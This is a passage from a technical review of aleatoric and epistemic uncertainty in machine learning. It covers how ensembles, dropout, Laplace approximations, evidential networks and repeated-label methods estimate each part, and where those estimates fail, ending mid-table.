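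The test can show that more of the same data helps, but it cannot show that more data won't help. A flat curve may only mean that the epistemic term is falling too slowly to detect. Even a rise proves little, because the term can fall later. For another pair of processes, which differed in how quickly their curves vary, it rose until about 12 examples and then fell. The test also can't detect a fall smaller than its margin. At input 4, the whole epistemic term was below 0.015 nats, so it could not have fallen by the required 0.021 nats. Finally, the test needs an accurate value for the epistemic term. Young can compute this value because the candidate models are known, but for a trained neural network it would usually come from the disagreement within an ensemble, which Young argues is unreliable.

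### Reducible by what?

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* avoids asking which part of uncertainty is epistemic and asks how far a learner's uncertainty would fall if it collected particular data. The expected reduction from m more observations is

**h(now) − E[h(after m more observations)]**

where h is the uncertainty, measured as before by the learner's expected loss, and the average is over the data that the real source would produce. Calculating it requires a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. It doesn't require Bayesian updating, or even a set of candidate models. With unlimited observations, the expected reduction becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible.

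In Young's noiseless problem, a policy of collecting labels at input 0 gives a reduction of zero, and a policy of collecting them at input 1 gives 0.693 nats. The two papers' formulas agree on this example but differ on the others. Young's formula gives the matching sensor a value of −0.693, while the expected reduction is zero because total uncertainty doesn't change. For the Gaussian processes at input 4, Young's value is negative while the expected reduction is positive. A learner should use the expected reduction if its goal is better predictions.

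A learner doesn't know what data the real source would produce, so it has to simulate future data from its own models. If it updates by Bayes' rule, and unlimited data would lead it to a single model, the expected reduction in uncertainty it computes this way is the mutual information. Because this calculation uses simulated data, mutual information is only an estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty.

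The newcomer's coin shows how far off mutual information can be as a prediction of how much total uncertainty will eventually fall. Suppose the coin is fair and the first flip comes up heads. The newcomer's forecast is now 67% heads, with a total uncertainty of 0.637 nats and a mutual information of 0.137 nats. The predicted fall is therefore 0.137 nats, but total uncertainty will rise by 0.057 nats as the forecast returns to 50%, so the error is 0.193 nats. Mutual information is a better estimate of how much the next flip will reveal about the coin's bias. The true expected amount is 0.085 nats, because the next flip is less likely to be heads than the newcomer thinks, so the error is 0.051 nats.

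*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* found the same pattern with Gaussian data whose mean and variance the learner had to estimate. The paper uses this pattern to explain why learners that request labels where mutual information is highest tend to do better than those that use total uncertainty, even in experiments where total uncertainty was the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. The likely reason is that a learner requesting labels a few at a time needs to estimate how much it will learn from the next one. The paper doesn't claim that this holds in every setting.

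### Data is only one resource

A learner can also improve by training for longer or by using a larger model. Alamri and colleagues argue that calling uncertainty reducible makes no sense without naming the resource that would reduce it. They build on a standard division of excess loss into three errors. Optimisation error arises when training stops before finding the best fit to the data, and more computation can reduce it. Estimation error comes from having too little data. Approximation error is the excess loss of the best model in the class, so only a richer class can remove it.

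They tested the effects of data and model size on a simulated yes-or-no problem in which a curved boundary separated the inputs where "yes" was more likely from those where "no" was. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could measure both how uncertain each model was and how far its predictions were from the truth. With few training examples, a neural network was overconfident. As they added data, its uncertainty rose to the true level and its predictions came closer to the truth. A learner that judged data by whether it reduced uncertainty would have wrongly concluded that the extra data didn't help.

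A logistic regression, by contrast, can only draw a straight boundary, so even with unlimited data it would have remained more uncertain than the truth warranted. As with the flat line fitted to a curve, a user might well mistake the model's error for noise. Alamri and colleagues then varied the width of the neural network. With 20,000 examples, networks one or two units wide were also too uncertain, but the extra uncertainty disappeared as they widened the network, so it had come from the model class.

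With only 200 examples, wider networks became overconfident, and an intermediate width gave the most accurate probabilities. In one set of trained models, the networks of width 2 and width 64 were equally far from the truth, but one was too uncertain and the other too confident. The size of a model's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. Alamri and colleagues tested the effects of data and model size but not of computation, because they trained every model until it stopped improving.

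### The case for keeping two kinds

Some critics would give up the strict division into epistemic and aleatoric. ICLR Blogposts calls it detrimental for many practical tasks and points to definitions that contradict each other. For example, a learner may have only two models left, each certain of a different outcome. Its epistemic uncertainty is the maximum possible, 0.693 nats, if defined as disagreement between models, but almost zero if defined as how many models remain possible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that two words can't cover everything researchers want to discuss, including a model's uncertainty, how far data will reduce it, how well the model predicts and how variable the outcomes are.

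Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). As Alamri and colleagues summarise the argument, whether uncertainty is reducible depends on a stated set-up, which specifies whether the learner may get more data, additional inputs or a richer class of models, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas or unstated assumptions, but the distinction itself is sound.

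This defence works easily for the inspector's alloys, but Young's problem is harder. If the set-up allows labels at input 1, the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. If it allows only more examples from input 0, the uncertainty is irreducible and so aleatoric by this definition, even though all of it falls in the epistemic term when measured by mutual information. Anyone who keeps the definition must give up mutual information as the measure in that set-up.

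A looser defence is that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle, by some data. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, because a label at input 1 would count. But the defender must then specify which data are allowed. If new kinds of measurement count, the inspector's uncertainty was epistemic from the start. So is uncertainty about a coin toss, for anyone who could measure the coin's motion precisely enough, and little would remain aleatoric except physical randomness such as radioactive decay. If the learner may collect labels at any input but no new measurements, the definition works, but the learner can no longer use it to tell whether the data it is about to collect will help, which was the main attraction of defining epistemic uncertainty as reducible.

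Young expects most practitioners to say that they only meant "reducible in principle", and replies that their methods assume more than that. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind. Researchers check estimates of epistemic uncertainty by showing that the estimates shrink as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used method has that decline built into its formula.

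The criticism applies less to a learner that can choose its inputs. In Young's problem, the mutual information between J and a label is 0.693 nats at input 1 and zero at input 0, so a learner that requests labels where mutual information is highest would pick input 1 and solve the problem at once. The trouble arises when the learner can't choose, or when it responds to a large epistemic term by drawing more examples from the source it already has.

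Both sides now agree that reducibility has to be relative to something. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* had already noted that it depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. Much of the remaining disagreement is about vocabulary. Alamri and colleagues would keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as long as their users state the learning scenario, whereas *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* would replace them. A third option is to define epistemic uncertainty by what the learner doesn't know, without mentioning data. Under that definition, the uncertainty about the hidden bit is epistemic whether or not anyone can label input 1, and how far it will shrink depends on where the next examples come from.

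## How do learning systems estimate the two parts?

The coin forecasters could compute their posteriors exactly, but nobody can do this for a neural network with millions of weights. Most practical methods replace the exact posterior with a few trained networks, or with an approximation built around a single network, and then apply the same identities for entropy or variance. Others train a network to output its uncertainty directly, or estimate the uncertainty from errors or repeated labels.

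### A network that outputs a mean and a variance

An ordinary regression network outputs one number, its best guess. With a second output, v, it can predict a whole bell curve for each input, with mean m and variance v. Training minimises the log loss of the actual outcome y under that curve. Apart from a constant, this is

**(y − m)²/(2v) + ½ ln v**

The first term penalizes errors more heavily when v is small, and the second penalizes large values of v. If the squared errors at similar inputs average 4, the loss is lowest at v = 4. The network therefore learns how large its errors usually are without any labels for the noise. The networks that Kendall and Gal trained to estimate distance learned their aleatoric uncertainty this way.

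At prediction time, v is the aleatoric estimate. A single network gives no epistemic estimate, because there are no other networks whose disagreement with it could be measured. The aleatoric estimate can also be wrong. If the network is too simple, as with the flat line fitted to a curve, v includes the network's own errors as well as the noise, so it is too large. A network that has memorised its training examples makes few errors on them, so it learns too small a v.

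### Ensembles

A deep ensemble provides the disagreement that a single network lacks. It consists of several copies of the same network trained on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and practitioners still often use it.

For example, three members might make these predictions for the same input:

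| Member | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Third | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The aleatoric estimate is the average of the three variances, 1.0. The average of the means is 2.4, and the members differ from it by −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The epistemic estimate is the average of the squared differences, 0.32/3, or about 0.107. The total variance is therefore about 1.107, and by this estimate even perfect knowledge of the process would cut the expected squared error by just under 10%.

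Dividing by three gives the variance between these three members. An estimate of how much networks trained this way disagree in general divides by two instead, which gives 0.16. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, use this second version for the spread between members, and warn that small ensembles add sampling error to the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

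The variance formula also doesn't measure disagreement about the noise. If all three means were 2.4, the epistemic variance would be zero even if the members' variances were 0.1, 1.0 and 1.9. Mutual information would be above zero, because the three bell curves would still differ.

For classification, each ensemble member outputs a probability for every class. The entropy identity then gives the two estimates, with each member counted as an equally probable model. The epistemic estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of members, so its maximum with five members is 1.61 nats, while total uncertainty over 1,000 classes can reach 6.91 nats.

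Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that these entropy formulas are still the most common choice for classification, but argue that the choice should depend on the task. If two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the epistemic term is 0.063 nats under log loss. Under zero-one loss it is zero, because both members favour "yes", so knowing which was right wouldn't change the guess. In their experiments, mutual information worked best for detecting unfamiliar kinds of input, while the zero-one version worked best for choosing which examples to label.

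### What does an ensemble's disagreement measure?

The members of a deep ensemble all learn from the same dataset, so their disagreement comes from randomness in training. A posterior, by contrast, is spread out because the data are limited. Jain and Bates examine how ensemble disagreement is related to posterior spread.

Jain and Bates start from the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates how much a result would change with a different sample of data. They give the training examples random weights, train a network on the weighted data, and repeat this many times. They prove that, as data accumulate, the mutual information computed from these networks approaches the Bayesian value, provided the true model is among the candidates and some technical conditions hold.

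The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. To separate the seed's effect from that of the data, they trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this meant 25 ensembles of 25 networks. Disagreement within an ensemble came from the seed, and the remaining disagreement came from the data. The data part was 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10. It was 30% as large on ImageNet, a much bigger photo collection, 37% on news articles and 66% on a set of 900 skin images. Disagreement in ordinary deep ensembles was 84% to 98% as large as the seed part.

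Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty, which helps explain why they work well. The experiments support this conclusion better than the proof does. The proof assumes that training finds the best fit to each reweighted dataset, and that with enough data there is only one such fit. Under these assumptions, the seed makes no difference and all the disagreement comes from the data. The proof therefore doesn't explain why disagreement caused entirely by the seed should match the Bayesian value.

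These experiments also suggest that someone who wants to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. A larger ensemble averages out the seed's effect on the prediction, but its members disagree about as much as before, so the epistemic estimate hardly changes. The experiments also do not rule out that more data would reduce the part due to the seed, since networks trained on more examples may agree more closely. An ensemble's disagreement is therefore an uncertain guide to what more data would achieve.

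### Dropout and the Laplace approximation

Training an ensemble of 25 networks takes 25 times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all units are active at prediction time, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off. It runs the same input through the network perhaps 50 times and treats each run as an ensemble member. The two estimates are then calculated with the same formulas as for an ensemble.

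The result depends on how often units drop out. Suppose ten units in the last layer each contribute 0.24 to an output of 2.4. Each run drops each unit with probability q and scales up the others to compensate. The variance of the output across runs is

**q/(1 − q) × (sum of the squared contributions)**

The squared contributions add up to 0.576, so with the same weights and data, the epistemic variance is 0.064 if q is 10% and 0.576 if q is 50%. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so more data lowers the estimate only by changing the weights. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that most methods have this problem, because the methods' settings directly influence the amount of epistemic uncertainty and so make the estimate largely arbitrary.

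The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network, but it measures how tightly the data pin down the weights. If a small change to a weight makes the loss much worse, the data determine that weight precisely. If the loss barely changes, many values remain plausible. The method approximates the posterior by a multidimensional bell curve centred on the trained weights, whose covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the loss's curvature. The epistemic variance of a prediction is then approximately

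**gᵀΣg**

where g is the gradient, which lists how much the prediction changes as each weight changes. For a line through the origin, y = wx, with noise variance 1 and 100 examples whose inputs have an average square of 1, the variance of w is 0.01. The gradient is x, so the epistemic variance is 0.01 at x = 1 and 0.09 at x = 3. Doubling the data doubles the curvature and halves both numbers. The aleatoric estimate is the noise variance, which the network has to learn separately.

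For a network with a million weights, Σ has a trillion entries, so users have to simplify it, for example by keeping only the diagonal. Computing the curvature also requires the training data, which developers of large language models rarely release. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) avoids the need for this data by treating all weights as independent and equally uncertain. The epistemic estimate is then the squared length of the gradient, and the aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives its answer. Computing both takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model.

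This shortcut ranked uncertain predictions in roughly the same order as a much more thorough Bayesian calculation on small artificial problems, with rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.99. But Grünefeld and colleagues set the common variance of the weights to 1, because its true value doesn't affect the ranking. The epistemic estimate therefore has no meaningful scale. It can show that one answer is more uncertain than another, but not how much the uncertainty would fall with more data.

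### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. For each input, it predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. With two classes, the output is a pair of counts. Counts of 1 and 1 describe the newcomer to the coin, for whom every bias is equally likely, and counts of 501 and 501 describe the forecaster who has seen 1,000 flips. The ratio of the counts gives the predicted probabilities, and a higher total means more confidence in those probabilities. The usual formulas then split the uncertainty, using the Dirichlet distribution in place of the posterior.

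Teaching the network the right total is difficult because a label shows which class occurred, but not how sure the network should have been. One family of methods averages the ordinary loss over all the class probabilities that the predicted distribution allows. Bengs and colleagues prove that minimising this average rewards false certainty. For a fair coin, the expected log loss is 0.693 nats if the network is certain of a 50% chance, but 1 nat if it considers every bias equally likely, because the average then includes biases that fit the coin badly. However small the sample, the training loss is lowest when the network is completely certain that each class's probability equals its observed frequency, so after a single head it would be certain that the coin always lands heads.

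Popular versions add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from an even spread. Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too large, the network stays uncertain even with unlimited data, and that if λ is too small, it is certain from the start. In their simulations with 1,000 flips of a fair coin, changing λ alone moved the entropy of the predicted distribution from 0 to 8.2 bits, out of a maximum of about 10.

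Their proofs leave open whether an intermediate value of λ might work, but for the coin under log loss, none does. The penalised loss is lowest when the network's output matches what the newcomer would believe after 1/λ flips with the observed share of heads. If λ is 0.01, the output expresses the confidence of someone who has seen 100 flips, whether the network was trained on ten flips or ten million. A Bayesian prior loses influence as data accumulate, but this penalty does not, because it applies to every training example.

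Setting λ to one divided by the number of flips would give the correct Bayesian answer for the coin. But the designer would then have built the decline in uncertainty into the loss, and Bengs and colleagues object that something outside the learner would be controlling its uncertainty. Young's criticism of methods with a built-in decline also applies, since the estimate would fall even in the hidden-bit problem.

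### Predicting the excess error

*DEUP* estimates epistemic uncertainty from a predictor's observed errors. It trains the main predictor, records that predictor's loss on unseen examples, and trains a second network to predict the loss from the input. It then subtracts an estimate of the noise and uses the remaining predicted excess loss as the epistemic estimate.

This can reveal errors that an ensemble's epistemic estimate does not capture. Suppose the average outcome at the input in the three-member example is 3.4 and the noise variance is 1.0. The ensemble's prediction of 2.4 then has an expected squared error of 2.0, of which 1.0 is excess loss. The ensemble's epistemic estimate was only 0.107 because it measures the spread of the members' predictions, which were all too low. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes that *DEUP* measures the expected loss of one particular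 predictor, whereas other methods average over many possible ones.

A learner that is still collecting data rarely has examples to set aside, and its errors change as it learns. *DEUP* therefore records the error on each new example just before the main predictor trains on it. The error predictor also receives information about the current state of learning, such as how many training examples lie near the input and how much the predictions of several models differ there. In the developers' experiments, giving the error predictor only the input wasn't enough. Without the extra information, it may keep predicting large errors where the main predictor has since improved.

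The estimate of excess loss then depends on the noise estimate. The main network's variance output is unsuitable as a noise estimate. For the flat line fitted to y = x², it equals the average squared error, so the excess would be zero. *DEUP* recommends measuring the outcome several times at the same input. Repeated measurements of x² at the same x would be identical, which correctly gives a noise estimate of zero and leaves the whole error as excess loss. If repeated measurements aren't possible, *DEUP* treats the whole predicted loss as an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty.

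### Why a second label helps

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain the value of repeated labels using the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model predicts 50% for every scan in a group it can't tell apart. Each scan might be ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not. With one doctor's label per scan, half the labels are "yes" in either case, so labeling more scans doesn't show which is true.

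A second, independent label for each scan reveals the difference. The two doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous, but never if every scan is clear. If a scan has probability p of a "yes", the doctors disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), twice the aleatoric variance. The table also includes an intermediate case, the learner with models at 0.1 and 0.9.

| True chance of "yes" | "Yes" labels | Pairs that disagree | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
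|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every scan | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10% for half, 90% for half | 50% | 18% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0% for half, 100% for half | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

For numerical outcomes, half the average squared difference between two measurements gives the noise variance in the same way.

Ahdritz and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. Their model predicts a mixture, such as "10% for half of these scans and 90% for the other half". They call it higher-order calibrated if the true probabilities occur in the predicted proportions among all inputs that receive the same prediction. The aleatoric estimate then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over those inputs. This holds without assumptions about how the data are generated, but the estimate can still be wrong for an individual scan. The epistemic part measures how much the true probabilities vary between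 inputs that receive the same prediction.

With two possible outcomes, two labels per input are enough to estimate the aleatoric variance. Estimating entropy takes more labels per input, because the rate at which pairs disagree doesn't determine it. The amount of data needed rises quickly with the number of classes and the number of labels per input. With two classes, the paper's theorem guarantees that about 1,000 label pairs for each group of inputs that share a prediction are enough to bring the predicted mixture of pairs within 0.1 of the true one, with 95% confidence. With ten classes the number rises to about 8,200 pairs, and with ten classes and ten labels per input, to nearly 13 million sets of labels. These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and fewer may be enough in practice.

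Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use pairs to train a single network. It learns to predict one expert's answer, then a second expert's answer to the same question after seeing the first. If the network already knows the true probabilities, the first answer gives it no useful information about the second. If it doesn't, the first answer should change its prediction. The epistemic variance for an answer y is

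**p(y) × [p(y again | y) − p(y)]**

where p(y again | y) is the probability that the second expert answers y if the first did. For the learner with models at 0.1 and 0.9, one "yes" raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.32, or 0.16, as in the table. For a coin known to be fair, it gives zero.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network's predictions for pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. An estimate of 0.0004, for example, means the true probability is within 0.09 of the prediction for at least 95% of such inputs. The method needs two independent labels for every training input, but no further labels at prediction time. On photographs labelled by at least 50 people each, their best network estimated an average squared gap of 0.054, and the actual value was 0.052. An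 ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014 when the actual value was 0.053.

The guarantee depends on calibration, which training doesn't ensure. Some of Johnson and colleagues' networks overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, so they had to add a penalty to discourage this. Repeated labels may also be unavailable. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which happen only once per patient. Two doctors can read the same X-ray, but their disagreement measures uncertainty about doctors' opinions, not about how the bone will heal.

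### Calibrating both parts together

Most datasets have only one label per input. *JUCAL* uses such labels to adjust the two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty after training. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which makes every prediction more confident or less. This can't help an ensemble that overestimates the noise but whose members disagree too little. *JUCAL* therefore uses two numbers, replacing each member's score with

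**[average score + c₂ × (member's score − average score)] / c₁**

Raising c₁ makes every member less confident, which mainly increases the aleatoric estimate. Raising c₂ moves the members' predictions further apart, which mainly increases the epistemic estimate. *JUCAL* tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair that gives the averaged prediction the lowest log loss on held-out examples.

For a yes-or-no question, the score can be the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Two members with log-odds of 0 and 2 give "yes" probabilities of 50% and 88%, for an average of 69%. Doubling c₂ from 1 to 2 moves their log-odds to −1 and 3, and the average falls to 61%. If both members have log-odds of 1, doubling c₂ leaves the prediction at 73%. The correction reduces confidence mostly where the members already disagree, so it can't help where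 they are all wrong in the same way.

The developers tested *JUCAL* on ensembles of language models that classified text. They used six tasks, with both the full training data and a tenth of it. *JUCAL* reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. Five models calibrated with it usually did better than 50 calibrated with temperature scaling, and used about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

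These results are for the averaged prediction, and a better average doesn't prove that the split is right. At any one input, many splits give the same average and therefore the same loss, so the fit can separate c₁ from c₂ only because the members disagree more at some inputs than at others. The two estimates did respond to data roughly as they should. On all six tasks, the epistemic estimate for the 50-model ensembles was lower with the full training data than with a tenth of it, while the aleatoric estimate did not fall consistently.

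## Do the estimates measure what they claim to measure?

To check an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, researchers need a true value to compare it with, and most datasets don't include one. They therefore build problems simple enough to solve exactly, or collect enough labels for each input to estimate the true probabilities. Young used the hidden-bit problem with 10% noise, where the true epistemic uncertainty about the label at input 1 stays at 0.3681 nats however many examples from input 0 the learner has.

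### An ensemble that agrees on 50%

Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a long series of these problems, each with a newly drawn hidden bit. The networks saw twelve coin flips from input 0, predicted the label at input 1, and then learned from the actual label. After ten training steps, the mutual information computed from the eight networks' predictions was 0.231 nats. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035, about a thousandth of the true value.

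The networks stopped disagreeing because training succeeded. The coin flips carry no information about the bit, so every network learned to predict 0.5, which has the lowest expected log loss. To represent the learner's ignorance, half the networks would have to predict 0.1 and the other half 0.9, which would give a mutual information of 0.368 nats. Instead, each trained network averages over the two possibilities itself, so they all agree. The early value of 0.231 did not measure that ignorance either, since it came from the networks' random starting weights.

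The ensemble's total uncertainty of 0.693 nats is correct, but the aleatoric estimate accounts for all of it, when the true aleatoric value is 0.325 nats. A user would conclude that the label is pure chance, although a few labels from input 1 would reveal the bit. Checking the predicted probabilities against observed frequencies wouldn't expose the mistake, because half of the labels are 1.

Young proves that disagreement vanishes for an ensemble of any size if training brings every member to the same best prediction. This condition closely fits networks trained on many small problems so that they can predict from a few examples of a new one. An ordinary deep ensemble, however, trains on a single dataset. If all its examples came from input 0, nothing would push the members towards 50% at input 1, and their predictions there would depend on something else.

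### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

Young uses linear models with more weights than training examples to show what ensemble disagreement could measure. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 0) and outcome 3. Training moves w₁ to 3. The example carries no information about w₂, so training leaves w₂ at its random starting value. The members of an ensemble all predict 3 at (1, 0), but at (0, 1) each predicts its own starting value of w₂.

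In general, the ensemble's variance at a new input is

**α²‖r‖²**

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and r is the part of the new input that no weighted sum of the training inputs can reproduce. If the true weights came from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the correct epistemic variance would be τ²‖r‖². The ensemble's estimate is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². With τ = 1, it is a hundred times too small if α is 0.1 and a hundred times too large if α is 10. Young trained ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 examples, at many values of α. Their variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, and equalled the true value only where α equalled τ.

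This failure is milder than the collapse. Both variances are proportional to ‖r‖², so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly, and its disagreement falls by the right proportion as new examples cover more directions. Because the scale of the disagreement is arbitrary, it may be good enough for choosing which input to investigate, but not for judging whether the remaining uncertainty is small. A designer who knows the prior can fix this. Earlier work that Young cites shows that ensemble members become samples from the posterior if their starting weights come from the prior and training stays anchored to those weights.

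Young argues that ordinary ensembles fall between these two cases because developers stop training early and tune the starting scale. As partial evidence on the other side, Jain and Bates found in experiments that deep ensembles reproduce the part of a bootstrap estimate that comes from the training seed, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. (A rank correlation is 1 when two quantities rank the inputs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.) But the assumptions behind their proof fail in the hidden-bit problem, where the data can't distinguish between the candidate models.

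Jain and Bates could compare the bootstrap directly with a posterior only in a two-parameter logistic regression, where the two agreed closely. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, they compared Monte Carlo dropout with an approximation to the bootstrap that needs less computation. The two sets of estimates were correlated, but those from the approximation were about a tenth as large, perhaps because it started from a single trained network and so missed the variation between random seeds. As with the linear models, the estimates' ranking of inputs seems more trustworthy than their size.

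### Larger networks disagree less

In image classifiers, too, the epistemic estimate can be small where ignorance should be large. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. The average epistemic estimate fell as the training set grew, as it should, but only above about a thousand photographs; below that, it rose with more data. On the smallest training sets, it was about the same for photographs the ensemble classified correctly as for those it got wrong.

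They then varied the width of simpler networks, using both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They expected the estimate to peak for wide networks with few examples, because their many weights can fit a small dataset in different ways. On CIFAR-10 it dipped there instead, and this dip is the "hole" in the paper's title. Accuracy didn't fall as the networks widened, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

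The dip matters for out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting kinds of input that were absent from training. When wide networks were trained on few photographs, pictures of house numbers received lower epistemic estimates than ordinary test photographs, so a detector based on the estimate did worse than guessing. The same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath couldn't explain. Detection worked well for wide networks trained on plenty of data.

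No theorem requires a neural network with more weights to be more uncertain, and a wide network's low estimate could mean that it has learned more. It is harder to justify an estimate that rises as a small training set grows, because a classifier that has seen a few hundred photographs surely has more left to learn than one that has seen a thousand.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that wide networks disagree less because they average internally. Averaging separate networks certainly reduces disagreement. Suppose half of all trained networks would predict 0.1 and half 0.9, giving an epistemic variance of 0.16. If we put the networks into groups of 16 and treat each group's average as one member, the variance between members falls to 0.16/16, or 0.01, and the mutual information falls from 0.368 nats to about 0.02. The networks' epistemic uncertainty is unchanged,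 but the calculation now omits most of their disagreement because it lies within the groups. Kirsch regrouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in this way. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the mutual information shrank and became less useful for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

On this hypothesis, a wide network behaves like one of these groups because its layers average over many units that would disagree if they predicted separately. Kirsch found that mutual information fell with width in ensembles trained on handwritten digits, while accuracy hardly changed. Kirsch also searched a single wide network for ten sets of its weights that each classified the digits well and differed from one another as much as possible. Together, the ten sets had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

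The hypothesis is plausible, but these results support it only moderately. The search rewarded differences between the sets, so some disagreement was likely, and Kirsch accepts that other mechanisms could explain the results. Widening the digit networks also made them slightly better at detecting that pictures of clothing were unfamiliar, so the smaller estimates were still informative.

### What a few members can show

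A small ensemble may give a low epistemic estimate simply because it has few members. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, worked out which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic values are possible. If an ensemble has five members and two classes, and every member is certain, the aleatoric estimate is zero and the averaged probability of each class is a multiple of 20%. The epistemic estimate can then only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. Any value in between requires at least one unsure member, which makes the aleatoric estimate positive.

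They prove that, for two classes and a given total, the aleatoric estimate is lowest when all the members but one are certain. It then equals

**h(s)/N**

where N is the number of members, s is the probability that the unsure member gives to one of the classes, and h(s) is the entropy of its prediction. This is at most (ln 2)/N, or 0.139 nats for five members, and the gaps occur only where the aleatoric estimate is below that level. Simulations support the same boundary for more than two classes, but the proof doesn't cover them.

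The limit matters most when predictions are confident. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction gives the less likely class a 2% chance. With five members, the epistemic estimate is largest if four give that class no chance and the fifth gives it 10%. The uncertainty in the fifth member's prediction then accounts for two thirds of the total, so the epistemic share can't exceed 34%. With fifty members, one could give that class a 100% chance and the rest could give it none, and all the uncertainty would be epistemic. The table applies the formula to two averaged predictions.

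| Members | Largest epistemic share, less likely class at 2% | Largest epistemic share, less likely class at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 22% |
| 10 | 49% | 32% |
| 20 | 66% | 42% |
| 50 | 100% | 55% |

Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so they face a tighter limit. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters. Both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates shrank as the networks grew, but the epistemic estimate shrank faster and made up only about 20% of the total for the largest networks. They regard the limit as one of several causes. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) points out that as the epistemic part disappears, total uncertainty becomes harder to distinguish from the aleatoric estimate.

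Adding members raised the epistemic share, partly by removing a statistical bias. If half of all networks predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the two members of an ensemble have an even chance of making the same prediction, which gives a mutual information of zero. The estimate therefore averages 0.184 nats, half the true value. Christensen and colleagues correct for this with the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with each member left out in turn and uses the change to remove most of the bias. With two members, the correction doubles the estimate, which gives the right average in this example. Once their ensembles of trained classifiers had at least as many members as classes, the corrected epistemic estimate stayed roughly constant as they added more.

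None of these studies measured how much the larger networks still had to learn. Christensen and colleagues' largest networks were also the most accurate and the best at detecting unfamiliar classes, so some of the fall in the epistemic estimate probably reflects real learning. To separate this learning from epistemic collapse, a researcher needs to know the networks' excess loss.

### Comparing the estimates with excess loss

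A Bayesian learner's mutual information is the excess log loss it expects, so a good epistemic estimate should be high where excess loss is high. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested 14 methods this way on CIFAR-10H, in which about fifty people labelled each of 10,000 test photographs. To calculate a network's excess loss on each photograph, they treated the proportions of these labels as the true probabilities.

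To score a method, they had the classifier skip the photographs with the highest epistemic estimates and measured the average excess loss on the rest. They repeated this for every possible number of skipped photographs and combined the results into one score. A perfect ranking by excess loss scores 0, and a random ranking scores 1. They also scored each method's aleatoric estimate on the same task. The table shows seven of the methods under log loss.

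| Method | Score of epistemic estimate | Score of aleatoric estimate | Rank correlation between the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
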